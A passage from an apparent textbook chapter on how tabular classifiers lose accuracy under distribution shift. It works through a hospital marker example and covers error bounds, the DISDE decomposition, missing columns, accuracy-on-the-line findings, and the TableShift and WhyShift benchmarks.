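This result is also about regression, and it depends on the correlation between records. For independent records, they argue, reweighting the training data to match the target leaves a standard forest's predictions essentially unchanged, because each leaf covers such a small region that the weights inside it hardly vary. For grouped records, the remedy is to choose the parameter based on the variance it would give on the target's feature values. In the simulation, this reduced the error on the shifted cases to 0.000110, about a third of the standard forest's. The method needs a sample of feature values from the target population, but no outcomes.

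## Why the score can be wrong for a new population

Suppose three other hospitals start using the marker rule, which is right for 94% of patients in the source hospital. Each differs from the source hospital in one respect, and the rule is less accurate in all three.

### The marker rule in three other hospitals

One is a referral centre, where many patients come because a family doctor found a high marker. There 60% of patients have a high marker, compared with 20% in the source hospital. The risk at each marker level is the same, so this is covariate shift. The rule's accuracy is

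$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.95 = 0.92.$$

The rule is right for 90% of high-marker patients and 95% of low-marker patients, and the referral centre has a larger share of high-marker patients. Under pure covariate shift, accuracy is a weighted average of those two figures, so no mix of patients can push it below 90%.

Another hospital is in the middle of an outbreak, and 60% of its patients have the disease instead of 22%. The disease affects the marker as it does elsewhere. A high marker still occurs in 81.8% of sick patients (the rule's sensitivity) and a low one in 97.4% of healthy patients (its specificity). This is label shift, and the accuracy is

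$$0.60 \times 0.818 + 0.40 \times 0.974 = 0.881.$$

The rule now misses 109 sick people in every 1,000 patients, up from 40.

The last is a heart hospital, where many patients take a drug that raises the marker. As in the source hospital, 20% of patients have a high marker, but only half of them have the disease. This is concept shift, with an accuracy of

$$0.20 \times 0.50 + 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.86.$$

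False alarms rise from 20 to 100 per 1,000 patients, and a rule that called everyone healthy would be just as accurate. Under concept shift, accuracy also has no lower limit like the 90% above, because the risk at either marker level could take any value.

| | Source hospital | Referral centre | Outbreak hospital | Heart hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of shift | none | covariate | label | concept |
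| Patients with a high marker | 20% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Patients with the disease | 22% | 56% | 60% | 14% |
| Risk if the marker is high | 90% | 90% | 98% | 50% |
| Risk if the marker is low | 5% | 5% | 22% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 92% | 88.1% | 86% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

In the referral centre, the AUROC rises slightly while accuracy falls. In the outbreak hospital, the AUROC does not change, although low-marker patients have more than four times the 5% risk that the rule assigns them. The heart hospital loses the most accuracy, but its patients' recorded features look exactly like those of the source hospital's patients.

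Real populations rarely differ in only one of these ways. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that one shift can change both the mix of patients and a given patient's risk, and that methods built for only one of these changes do not correct for both.

### Bounds on the loss

If we knew how different two populations were, we could limit how much accuracy a classifier loses between them. One measure of difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two populations assign to the same event. In a small example it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between matching cells. "The classifier is wrong" is itself an event, so its probability cannot differ between the populations by more than this distance. With $P$ for the source, $Q$ for the target and $R$ for the error rate,

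$$|R_P - R_Q| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The marker rule has four cells, one for each combination of marker and outcome. The share of patients in the "high marker, sick" cell is 8 percentage points lower at the heart hospital than at the source hospital, and the share in the "high marker, healthy" cell is 8 points higher. The rule is right about patients in the first cell and wrong about those in the second, so its accuracy falls by 0.08, which is exactly the distance between the two hospitals' distributions.

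The distance to the referral centre is 0.40, but accuracy falls by only 0.02. Most of the difference is that the referral centre has more high-marker sick patients and fewer low-marker healthy ones, and the rule classifies both groups correctly. The distance to the outbreak hospital is 0.38, and accuracy falls by 0.06. Across the three hospitals, accuracy falls less as distance increases. The bound is loose, as *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) explains, because it allows the classifier's errors to fall on any set of cases, including the worst possible one.

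Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, tightened it by considering only the errors that a given class $H$ of classifiers could make. Their measure of difference, $d_{H\Delta H}$, takes two classifiers from $H$ and compares how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. It is twice the largest such gap over all pairs in $H$. For every classifier $h$ in $H$,

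$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(P, Q) + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve.

A classifier that sees only the marker can follow it, reverse it, call everyone sick or call everyone healthy. Any two of these four disagree about all patients, only those with a high marker or only those with a low one. The share of patients with a high marker differs by 40 points between the source hospital and the referral centre, so the rate at which two classifiers disagree differs by at most 40 points. The marker rule is the best single classifier for both populations, with errors of 6% at the source hospital and 8% at the referral centre, which sum to $\lambda = 0.14$. The bound on its error rate at the referral centre is $0.06 + 0.40 + 0.14 = 0.60$, while its true error rate there is 0.08.

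For the heart hospital, the middle term is zero because the marker is high equally often in both places. The change affects only $\lambda$, which is $0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20$. The bound is 0.26, while the true error is 0.14.

Developers can estimate the middle term without knowing any outcomes in the target population. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell source records from target records. But the estimate needs a large correction for sample size. With 5,000 unlabelled records from each population and a linear classifier on nine features, the correction is 0.78 at 95% confidence, which makes the bound on the error rate useless even before adding the other terms. Tree ensembles are more flexible than linear classifiers and would need an even larger correction.

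The term $\lambda$ is a bigger obstacle, since it depends on target outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues treat adapting a classifier as sensible only when $\lambda$ is small. If no classifier in $H$ does well in both populations, training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target. Their theorem is therefore useful only to someone who has an independent reason to think the two populations follow roughly the same rule.

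### What unlabelled records cannot show

Suppose the outbreak hospital sends its marker readings to the developer but no diagnoses. The developer sees that 50% of patients have a high marker instead of 20%. If this is covariate shift, the rule's accuracy there is 92.5%. If it is label shift, the accuracy is 88.1%. Both explanations fit the readings perfectly, so collecting more readings would not help the developer tell which accuracy is correct.

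Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if a developer knows the source distribution perfectly, including outcomes, and the exact distribution of features in the target, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target is determined only if the developer's assumptions about the shift allow only one possible $p(y \mid x)$ for the target. Assuming covariate shift is enough if the target has no feature values that the source lacks, because $p(y \mid x)$ is then the same in both. Assuming label shift is also enough, because the developer can work out the new prevalence from the target's features and then use Bayes' rule to get $p(y \mid x)$. A method that gives correct estimates under one of these assumptions will be wrong under the other. No estimator works for every shift, and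 one that works on a benchmark does so because some assumption, perhaps unstated, holds there.

Collecting more unlabelled data from the new population does not solve the problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues this using two target populations that have identical feature distributions but different outcomes across two regions of the feature space. More unlabelled records improve the estimate of the feature distribution, but they cannot show which of the two populations is the target.

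Assuming a limit on the shift can restore a guarantee. For instance, if no combination of features and outcome is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, the rule's error rate in the target is at most 12%, twice its 6% in the source. But the assumption concerns outcomes, so unlabelled records cannot confirm it. In the heart hospital, healthy patients with a high marker are five times as common as in the source, and no one could tell this from the marker readings.

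Covariate shift is the assumption people make most often, but it does not ensure that a classifier will work in the new population. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner with labelled source records and unlabelled target records. They considered three assumptions: the features are distributed similarly in both populations, some classifier in the chosen class does well in both, and the shift is a covariate shift. If either of the first two is dropped, the other two do not guarantee success.

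The standard remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to source records that resemble the target. For some pairs of problems that look the same in all the data the learner has, reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one and badly damages it in the other.

The impossibility theorems are compatible with Garg and colleagues' result that covariate shift is enough, because Garg and colleagues assume a developer who knows both distributions exactly, while the learner in the theorems has a finite sample. If that sample contains no patients of a kind that is common in the target, knowing that their risk is the same in both places doesn't help.

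### Splitting a drop into its parts

With some labelled target records, a developer can also investigate which kind of shift caused a drop in accuracy. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose a method for this called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It needs enough target labels to measure the classifier's error, which is usually far fewer than retraining would need.

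We can compare risks between two populations only for kinds of patient that occur in both. DISDE therefore constructs a third, fictitious population from the kinds of patient that the source hospital and the referral centre have in common.

1. Measure the error rate on held-out source records (6%) and on labelled target records (8%).
2. Pool the feature values from both hospitals without the outcomes, and train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to predict which hospital each record came from. With equal numbers from each, a high-marker record has a 75% chance of coming from the referral centre, and a low-marker record has a 33% chance.
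3. Define the shared distribution, which is proportional to $\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$, with $p$ and $q$ for the source and target feature distributions. It is high where both are high and close to zero where either is. In the shared population, 36% of patients have a high marker.
4. Weight each source record by the predicted chance that it came from the target, and each target record by the chance that it came from the source. (If the two samples differ in size, the weights need a correction.) Each weighted sample then has the shared mix of patients, 36% with a high marker.
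5. Compute the weighted error rate in each sample. Both come to $0.36 \times 0.10 + 0.64 \times 0.05 = 6.8\%$.

Write $R_P^S$ and $R_Q^S$ for the weighted error rates of the source and target records. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{(R_P^S - R_P)}_{\text{more hard cases}} + \underbrace{(R_Q^S - R_P^S)}_{\text{changed outcomes}} + \underbrace{(R_Q - R_Q^S)}_{\text{new cases}}.$$

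The drop in accuracy at the referral centre splits into three parts of 0.8, 0 and 1.2 points. The first part arises because the centre has more of the hard patients that the source already had. The second compares the same kinds of patient in both hospitals, so it is zero unless their outcomes differ. The third comes from patients who are common in the target and rarer in the source. For the heart hospital the parts are 0, 8 and 0, so the whole drop comes from different outcomes among the same kinds of patient.

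The result for the outbreak hospital is less obvious, at about 0.6, 9.0 and −3.6 points. Label shift changes the risk at each marker level, so DISDE counts it in the middle part, Y|X-shift, together with true concept shift. Cai and colleagues note that the method can condition on the outcome instead of the features, which attributes the hospital's whole loss to the change in prevalence. Both decompositions are correct, so the "Y|X-shift" in a DISDE result may include a change in prevalence.

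Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts they had constructed, so they knew the right answers. They trained a random forest on West Virginia census data to predict whether people had jobs, leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the loss to changed outcomes, give or take about one, and only 2.1 to the other two parts combined. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

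In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was applied to the general population. Nearly all of the accuracy loss, 17.2 points, was attributed to new cases absent from the training data, and the remedy was to collect records of older people. When young people were merely overrepresented, more of the loss was attributed to hard cases that the training data contained, so reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

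DISDE can also show why a remedy failed. One popular method, DANN, trains a neural network to represent its inputs so that source and target look alike. Cai and colleagues applied DANN to satellite images, where an ordinary network had lost about 7.4 points between earlier and later years, all of it from changes in the inputs. With DANN, the loss from changed inputs fell to 1.7 points, but the loss from changed outcomes rose from zero to 5.3, so the total was still about 7.

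The method compares only two populations at a time, works only for measures that average a loss over individual records (so not for AUROC), and fails if the two populations have no kinds of case in common. It also depends on a good domain classifier, and there is no agreed best way to train one.

### From California to Puerto Rico

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied DISDE to naturally occurring shifts in tabular data. In one task, they predicted from nine census columns whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, training on 20,000 people in California and testing on 4,000 in Puerto Rico. The best XGBoost model was right for 81.7% of Californians and 71.4% of Puerto Ricans, a drop of 10.3 points. DISDE attributed 89% of that drop, about 9.2 points, to income differences between Californians and Puerto Ricans with the same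 recorded features.

To find the people whose outcomes had changed most, they then fitted one model to each place, using the shared distribution, and a shallow decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The largest differences were among college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. These jobs depend on communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so the researchers added a column for English proficiency from the census database. This reduced the drop to 2.1 points. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revised version of the same work, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that the new column improved target accuracy for all 22 algorithms they tried.

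Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic vignette, not a rigorous analysis. They chose the column after seeing where the model failed, and the same column did not significantly improve a model moved from California to South Dakota. The improvement also doesn't prove that language lowers incomes in Puerto Rico. It only requires that Californians with weak English have incomes more like Puerto Ricans' than other Californians do.

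When the right column is unknown or unobtainable, the alternative is to label records from the target population, and the choice of records matters. The researchers added 250 Puerto Rican records to the training data, drawn either at random or only from the group that the shallow tree had identified. Records from that group improved accuracy more than the random ones.

Puerto Rico was a typical case. In 87% of the 169 source-target pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, changed outcomes accounted for more than half of the drop. The pairs come from only five datasets, all on US census topics or road traffic, so the exact percentage may not carry over to medicine or lending. In the enlarged version of the study, which used eight datasets, this type of shift was still the most common.

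### Why missing variables cause concept shift

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out much of the information that determines the label. Nine census columns, for example, contain only a little of what determines someone's income, whereas a photograph contains most of what a person needs to name the object in it.

The mechanism is simple. Let $c$ be a variable that affects the outcome but has no column. The risk that a model can learn is an average over its values:

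$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\; p(c \mid x).$$

Even if $p(y \mid x, c)$ is the same in every population, $p(y \mid x)$ changes whenever people with the same recorded features $x$ have a different mix of the unrecorded factors $c$.

In the heart hospital, $c$ is the drug that raises the marker. Suppose patients with a high marker have a 98% risk if they do not take the drug and an 18% risk if they do. In the source hospital, 10% of high-marker patients take it, so their average risk is 90%. In the heart hospital, 60% take it, so the average is 50%. Patients with the same marker and the same prescription have the same risk in both hospitals. The apparent concept shift comes from a change in the share of high-marker patients who take the drug.

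If the table had a column for the drug, the developer would change the rule to predict disease only for high-marker patients who do not take the drug. Accuracy would then be 95.3% in the source hospital and 93.7% in the heart hospital. The drop would shrink from 8 points to 1.6, much as it did with education in Maryland and English in Puerto Rico. So whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on which columns are recorded.

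The drug column raises accuracy by 1.3 points in the source hospital and by 7.7 points in the heart hospital. A developer who has data only from the source hospital would see only the smaller gain, and might reasonably leave the column out to save the cost of collecting it.

In medicine, the missing variables can be hard to record. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists genomic alterations and differences in the standard of care between centres as examples. A better treatment at one hospital gives its patients different outcomes from patients elsewhere with matching records.

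Missing variables also tend to hurt some groups much more than others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a diagnostic called SHIFT, which searches for the subgroups with the largest drops in performance and tests whether the mix of people in them or their outcomes changed. When a model that predicts health insurance coverage was moved from one US state to another, SHIFT identified unemployed people and people whose parents were not in the labour force. US coverage often comes with a job, and states differ in what they offer people without one, so a model trained in one state would be expected to fail for these groups first.

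### Columns that disappear after deployment

A classifier can also lose a column it had in training, for example when a laboratory stops offering a test or a sensor fails. Models need a value in every column, so the software usually fills the gap with the column's average or most common value. If the source hospital stopped measuring the marker and its software entered "low" for everyone, the rule would call every patient healthy. Its accuracy would fall from 94% to 78%, and it would miss all 220 sick people in every 1,000, although nothing about the patients had changed. The recorded data would have shifted in two ways, because every recorded marker would be low and 22% of patients with a low reading would be sick, up from 5%.

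In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on twelve public datasets. They trained 24 models on complete tables, then removed columns from the test records and filled the gaps with averages or the most common values. The table below gives results for some of the models on the four datasets with two classes. The losses are relative, so a 10% loss lowers an accuracy of 90% to 81%.

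| Model | Type | Rank, all columns | Loss, 20% of columns missing | Loss, 40% missing | Rank, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | neural network that compares records | 1 | 16.1% | 27.1% | 24 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 2 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 4 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 3 | 7.6% | 21.8% | 23 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 5 | 6.5% | 19.2% | 21 |
| TabPFN (early version) | foundation model | 7 | 4.8% | 11.8% | 13 |
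| TabLLM | fine-tuned language model | 9 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3 |
| MLP | plain neural network | 13 | 2.4% | 6.2% | 7 |
| NODE | neural network | 22 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 20 |

XGBoost and LightGBM fall from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. A likely reason is that whenever a tree splits on a column, it sends every record with the same filled-in value down the same branch. This happens in every tree that uses the column, so, as with the 90-year-old patient, the trees share their errors and combining them does not help. CatBoost also combines trees but holds up much better, so this can't be the full explanation. NODE loses the least accuracy, but it started out so inaccurate that it still ranks 20th.

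The loss in performance also depends on which columns are missing. Across the datasets, it grew roughly in line with the sum of the missing columns' correlations with the outcome (the loss and this sum had a correlation of 0.74). A developer can compute those correlations from the training table before deployment, so this is one of the few kinds of shift whose effect is partly predictable. The estimate would be rough, because Cheng and colleagues deleted columns artificially, and some of their datasets are tiny (one has 150 records). Boosted-tree programs also have their own way of handling missing values, but the main comparison used the same filling rule for every model.

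Tabular foundation models can also lose accuracy when new records no longer match the labelled rows. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) tested such models on six datasets that predict disease from the abundance of gut microbes. They left the most informative microbes untouched and altered only the rest, by deleting abundant but uninformative microbes, turning more readings into zeros, or replacing zeros with false positives. Every alteration lowered performance, and false positives lowered it the most.

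## Whether models that score higher at home score higher elsewhere

The marker rule was less accurate in all three new hospitals than in its own, but that alone is not a reason to replace it, because another rule might have lost even more accuracy. The marker rule was more accurate than the simplest alternative, calling everyone healthy, in the source hospital (94% to 78%), the referral centre (92% to 44%) and the outbreak hospital (88.1% to 40%). It lost its lead only under concept shift, in the heart hospital, where both rules were 86% accurate.

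The classifier that follows the marker could not have lost its lead under pure covariate shift, because it predicts the likelier outcome at each marker level, and a new mix of patients does not change which outcome is likelier. In the heart hospital, however, the two outcomes became equally likely among high-marker patients, so following the marker no longer helped with them. Real classifiers are all imperfect, each with its own weaknesses, so experiments are needed to find out whether their ranking holds in a new setting. Researchers ran the first large experiments on images.

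### Accuracy on the line

In 2018 and 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes as closely as they could. Classifiers scored substantially lower on the new images, but their new and old scores were almost perfectly correlated. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this pattern extends. They trained over 3,000 models, from logistic regression and random forests to the best neural networks of the time. They used only source images for training, except for some models that they had first trained on another collection. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out source images against its accuracy on images from elsewhere.

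The points fall closest to a straight line after a transformation called the probit. It replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $a$ of the area to its left. The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = c + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}).$$

For example, with $c = 0$ and $b = 0.7$, a model that scores 90% at home scores 81.5% elsewhere, one that scores 94% gets 86.2%, and one that scores 97% gets 90.6%. These models lose between six and nine points, but their order stays the same. This pattern is now called accuracy on the line.

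The lines fitted closely. $R^2$, the share of the variation in (transformed) target accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.995 for one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 0.996 for rebuilt ImageNet. It was 0.984 for satellite photographs, where the target images came from later years and the researchers scored each model on its worst region of the world. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more source data moved it along the line.

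If target accuracy rises along a line with held-out accuracy, a developer can expect the model that scores highest on the held-out set to score highest on the target too. The held-out score alone doesn't give the target accuracy, because the line's slope and offset differ from one shift to another. Fitting the line requires labeling target records and scoring several models on them.

Some shifts showed no linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new data. In one case, models had to detect tumour tissue in microscope images from a hospital absent from training. Models with about 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. The relationship was also weaker for photographs from wildlife cameras, where models pretrained on ImageNet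 followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photographs.

Miller and colleagues also describe a simplified setting in which a line has to appear. There are two equally common classes, and each class's records scatter around their own centre by the same amount $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the scatter by $\gamma$, and pushes the centres by $\beta$ in a random direction. A linear classifier fitted without any information about that direction then follows a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With probability $1-\delta$, its distance from the line on the probit scale is at most

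$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The random push matters little when $d$ is large, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost certain to be nearly irrelevant to any given classifier.

Tables do not have the protection that a large number of features gives. Take $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and a classifier with 94% accuracy at home. With 100,000 features, the formula gives a 95% probability that its target accuracy is between 86.1% and 86.3%. With nine features, the range is 74% to 94%. This setting is far too simple to describe a real table, but it gives one reason to doubt that the tight linear trends found for images will hold for tables.

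### Effective robustness

Once models follow a line, a high target accuracy can come from two sources. A model may simply be better at the task, or it may cope with the shift better than its held-out accuracy would suggest. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate them. Let $\beta(x)$ now stand for the target accuracy that ordinary models with held-out accuracy $x$ achieve, as read off the fitted line. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

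$$\rho(f) = \text{target accuracy of } f - \beta(\text{source accuracy of } f).$$

In their example, one model scores 80% at home and 75% elsewhere, and another scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models follow the line with slope 0.7 above, we would expect the first to score 72.2% elsewhere and the second 81.5%. The first therefore has an effective robustness of +2.8 points and the second −5.5, although the second is still 1 point more accurate elsewhere.

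Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including 86 models whose developers had tried to make them robust. Most of these attempts produced no effective robustness to natural shifts, as opposed to artificial ones such as added noise. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. In the high-accuracy range, three of the best examples had an effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points. Another network, trained on the same 300 million images as one of these, had −0.23 points.

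Effective robustness alone is a poor criterion for choosing a model. Some networks in the study, trained to resist deliberate tampering with images, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. Yet those built on one common design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same design with ordinary training, and their accuracy fell less because it started lower.

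### Whether ensembling adds any

Averaging many models raises held-out accuracy (see the sections on bagging and boosting). If it also lifted a model above the line, an ensemble would be a better choice for a new population than a single model with the same held-out accuracy. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this with neural networks in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). Their single models were 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. Each ensemble averaged the predictions of four copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images.

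The ensembles were more accurate than their members on both source and target images, but they fell on the same line as the single models. Abe and colleagues fitted separate lines to ensembles and single models, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%. The same held for two measures of the quality of the predicted probabilities. Mixing networks of different designs did not help. In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks had nearly the same probability error as a single larger network, on both source and target images. The ensemble and the larger network also tended to improve on a single small network for the same images.

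They also looked at whether disagreement between the members of an ensemble reveals that an image is unfamiliar. Members disagreed more on target images, but each member was also less confident on those images. At the same level of confidence, disagreement was about the same for source and target images.

This evidence covers only neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Abe and colleagues say it need not apply to random forests or boosted trees, and expect that it may depend on using such large networks. As the section on ensembles showed, a forest can have a real advantage over a single tree where training data are thin. In Miller and colleagues' image experiments, classical methods followed the same line as deep networks, but people rarely use trees on raw images, so the comparison that matters for tree ensembles is on tabular data.

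### TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks with yes-or-no outcomes from health, finance, education and public policy. In each task, the source and target populations differ in a specified way, such as region or type of insurance. The researchers compared 19 methods: three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a plain neural network, five neural networks designed for tables, and ten methods meant to resist shift. They ran 100 tuning trials for each method on each task and kept the setting with the best validation accuracy on the source population, using no information about the target.

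The table lists the shift gap of a tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model, whichever did better on source validation records.

| Task | Source and target differ in | Positive outcomes, source | Positive outcomes, target | Shift gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer correct | school | 69.5% | 43.7% | −34.49 |
| Repayment of a home credit line | estimated risk level | 25.5% | 56.9% | −22.58 |
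| Public health insurance | disability status | 22.4% | 63.6% | −14.46 |
| Low college completion rate | type of institution | 12.7% | 31.1% | −11.16 |
| Death in intensive care patients | type of insurance | 8.5% | 12.4% | −6.30 |
| Sepsis within six hours | length of stay | 1.2% | 7.5% | −6.05 |
| Hospital readmission | admission source | 41.6% | 49.4% | −5.94 |
| High blood lead in children | poverty level | 2.9% | 8.0% | −5.12 |
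| Diabetes | race | 12.7% | 17.4% | −4.48 |
| High blood pressure | body mass index | 40.2% | 58.4% | −4.36 |
| Long stay in intensive care | type of insurance | 39.8% | 45.6% | −3.39 |
| Voting | region | 80.4% | 75.4% | −2.58 |
| Food stamps | region | 19.1% | 22.0% | −2.39 |
| Unemployment | education | 3.4% | 5.2% | −1.28 |
| Income | region | 32.1% | 39.8% | −1.25 |

These gaps don't represent what usually happens when a classifier is used in a new setting, because Gardner and colleagues admitted a task only if tuned models had a statistically significant gap. Where there was no obvious way to divide the data, they tried each candidate group as the target and kept the division with the largest gap. As a result, in all 15 tasks, the outcome that is more common in the source is less common in the target, which hurts any model that leans towards the common outcome.

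No method consistently beat the boosted trees. CatBoost did best, averaging 99.4% of the highest target accuracy any method achieved on each task. XGBoost and LightGBM averaged 96.4%, about the same as the better neural networks. Several methods designed to resist shift did much worse. One, which trains for the outcome class the model predicts less well, scored 36.4% on the insurance task, where CatBoost scored 69.0%.

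Gardner and colleagues report that the robustness methods shrank the gaps but lowered held-out accuracy. CatBoost's average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 79.4% under shift, while that of Group DRO, which trains for the worst-served subpopulation, fell only from 83.2% to 79.1%. But Group DRO could not run on the school task, which has hundreds of training schools, and CatBoost's average includes its 36-point loss there. On the nine tasks that both methods completed, CatBoost fell from 85.3% to 81.8%, a smaller loss than Group DRO's, and it started from a higher accuracy.

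Across all tasks and methods, held-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with target accuracy. The shift gap had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in prevalence. Gardner and colleagues report that held-out accuracy and the prevalence change together account for over 99% of the variation in target accuracy. That figure is probably too high. The same regression on XGBoost's 15 pairs of accuracies accounts for about 77% of the variation with an intercept. Without one, the figure is 99%, because $R^2$ then measures how far the accuracies are from zero instead of how much they differ from each other.

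Prevalence still accounts for nearly the whole accuracy gap in some tasks. Only 1.2% of the source records in the sepsis task are positive, compared with 7.5% in the target, so a rule that always predicts "no sepsis" is right 98.8% of the time at home and 92.5% in the target. Eleven of the twelve methods that ran on this task had exactly that accuracy at home and were within 0.1 points of it in the target, where LightGBM did only 0.3 points better. The sepsis gap therefore reflects how much more common sepsis is among the target patients, and is almost no evidence of how well the models recognise it. The gap for deaths in intensive care is about the same size but means more, since LightGBM got 94.6% at home, three points above the rule that predicts survival for everyone.

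### WhyShift

Source and target accuracy have a much less orderly relationship in WhyShift, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built for their work on census and traffic data. It has 22 methods, including tree ensembles, neural networks, methods that train for worst-case populations, and methods for imbalanced data and for fairness. They ran each method with 200 settings on each source-target pair, for over 86,000 configurations in all. Each pair has its own plot of target accuracy against source accuracy, with one point per configuration. The table below gives the $R^2$ for each pair, the accuracy that the best XGBoost model lost, and the share of that loss that DISDE, the method described in the previous section, attributed to concept shift.

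| Task and move | Accuracy drop, points | Share from concept shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.501 |
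| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The two moves with little concept shift clearly have the best fits. Liu and colleagues created the move from young to older people by sampling Californians so that 80% of the source group were aged 25 or under and 80% of the target group were over 25. Models lost more accuracy on this move than on the move to Puerto Rico, but their held-out accuracy predicted their target accuracy far better. Models can therefore lose a lot of accuracy and still keep roughly the same ranking.

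Concept shift alone does not determine the fit. Of the six moves where concept shift dominates, the taxi move had the highest $R^2$, even though all of its loss came from concept shift. The accident data had the lowest concept-shift share of the six and showed no relationship between scores at home and elsewhere. With only eight moves, it would be rash to conclude more from the table than that its last two rows differ from the rest. But concept shift accounted for most of the loss in the great majority of this collection's large drops, as the previous section reported, and for over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of them.

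The marker rule lost its lead in the heart hospital by the same mechanism. Under covariate shift, a model that is better on most kinds of case usually stays better. Under concept shift, a model's lead at home can come from patterns that no longer hold in the target, and the held-out score does not distinguish those patterns from the ones that do.

### Pooled tasks and single tasks

TableShift reports a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy at home and accuracy in the target, but most of the shifts in WhyShift have an $R^2$ of about 0.5 or less. The main reason is probably that WhyShift computes the relationship separately for each shift, while TableShift pools all 15 of its tasks, which differ widely in difficulty. Most methods get about 97% at home and 96% in the target on unemployment, but only about 65% and 60% on hospital readmission. Pooling such tasks produces a strong correlation even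 if the ranking of methods within each task is random.

A rule that learns nothing and always predicts the source's more common outcome shows how strong this effect is. On voting, the rule is right for 80.4% of source records and 75.4% of target records. On high blood pressure, it is right for 59.8% and 41.6%. Across the 15 tasks, its source and target accuracies have a correlation of about 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 for the trained models. The pooled correlation is therefore no evidence that a model that does better on source data also does better on target data.

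Answering that question requires comparing models' accuracies within each task, which Gardner and colleagues report in their appendix. The table below covers six tasks and the nine methods not designed to resist shift. For each task, it gives the correlation between the nine methods' held-out and target accuracies.

| Task | Correlation across nine methods | Best at home (home, target accuracy) | Best in the target (home, target accuracy) |
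|---|---|---|---|
| College completion | 0.97 | CatBoost (95.7%, 88.5%) | CatBoost |
| Food stamps | 0.95 | CatBoost, tied with two networks (84.9%, 82.5%) | CatBoost |
| Public insurance | 0.72 | CatBoost (81.4%, 69.0%) | CatBoost |
| Income | 0.61 | CatBoost (83.2%, 81.4%) | FT-Transformer (82.5%, 81.8%) |
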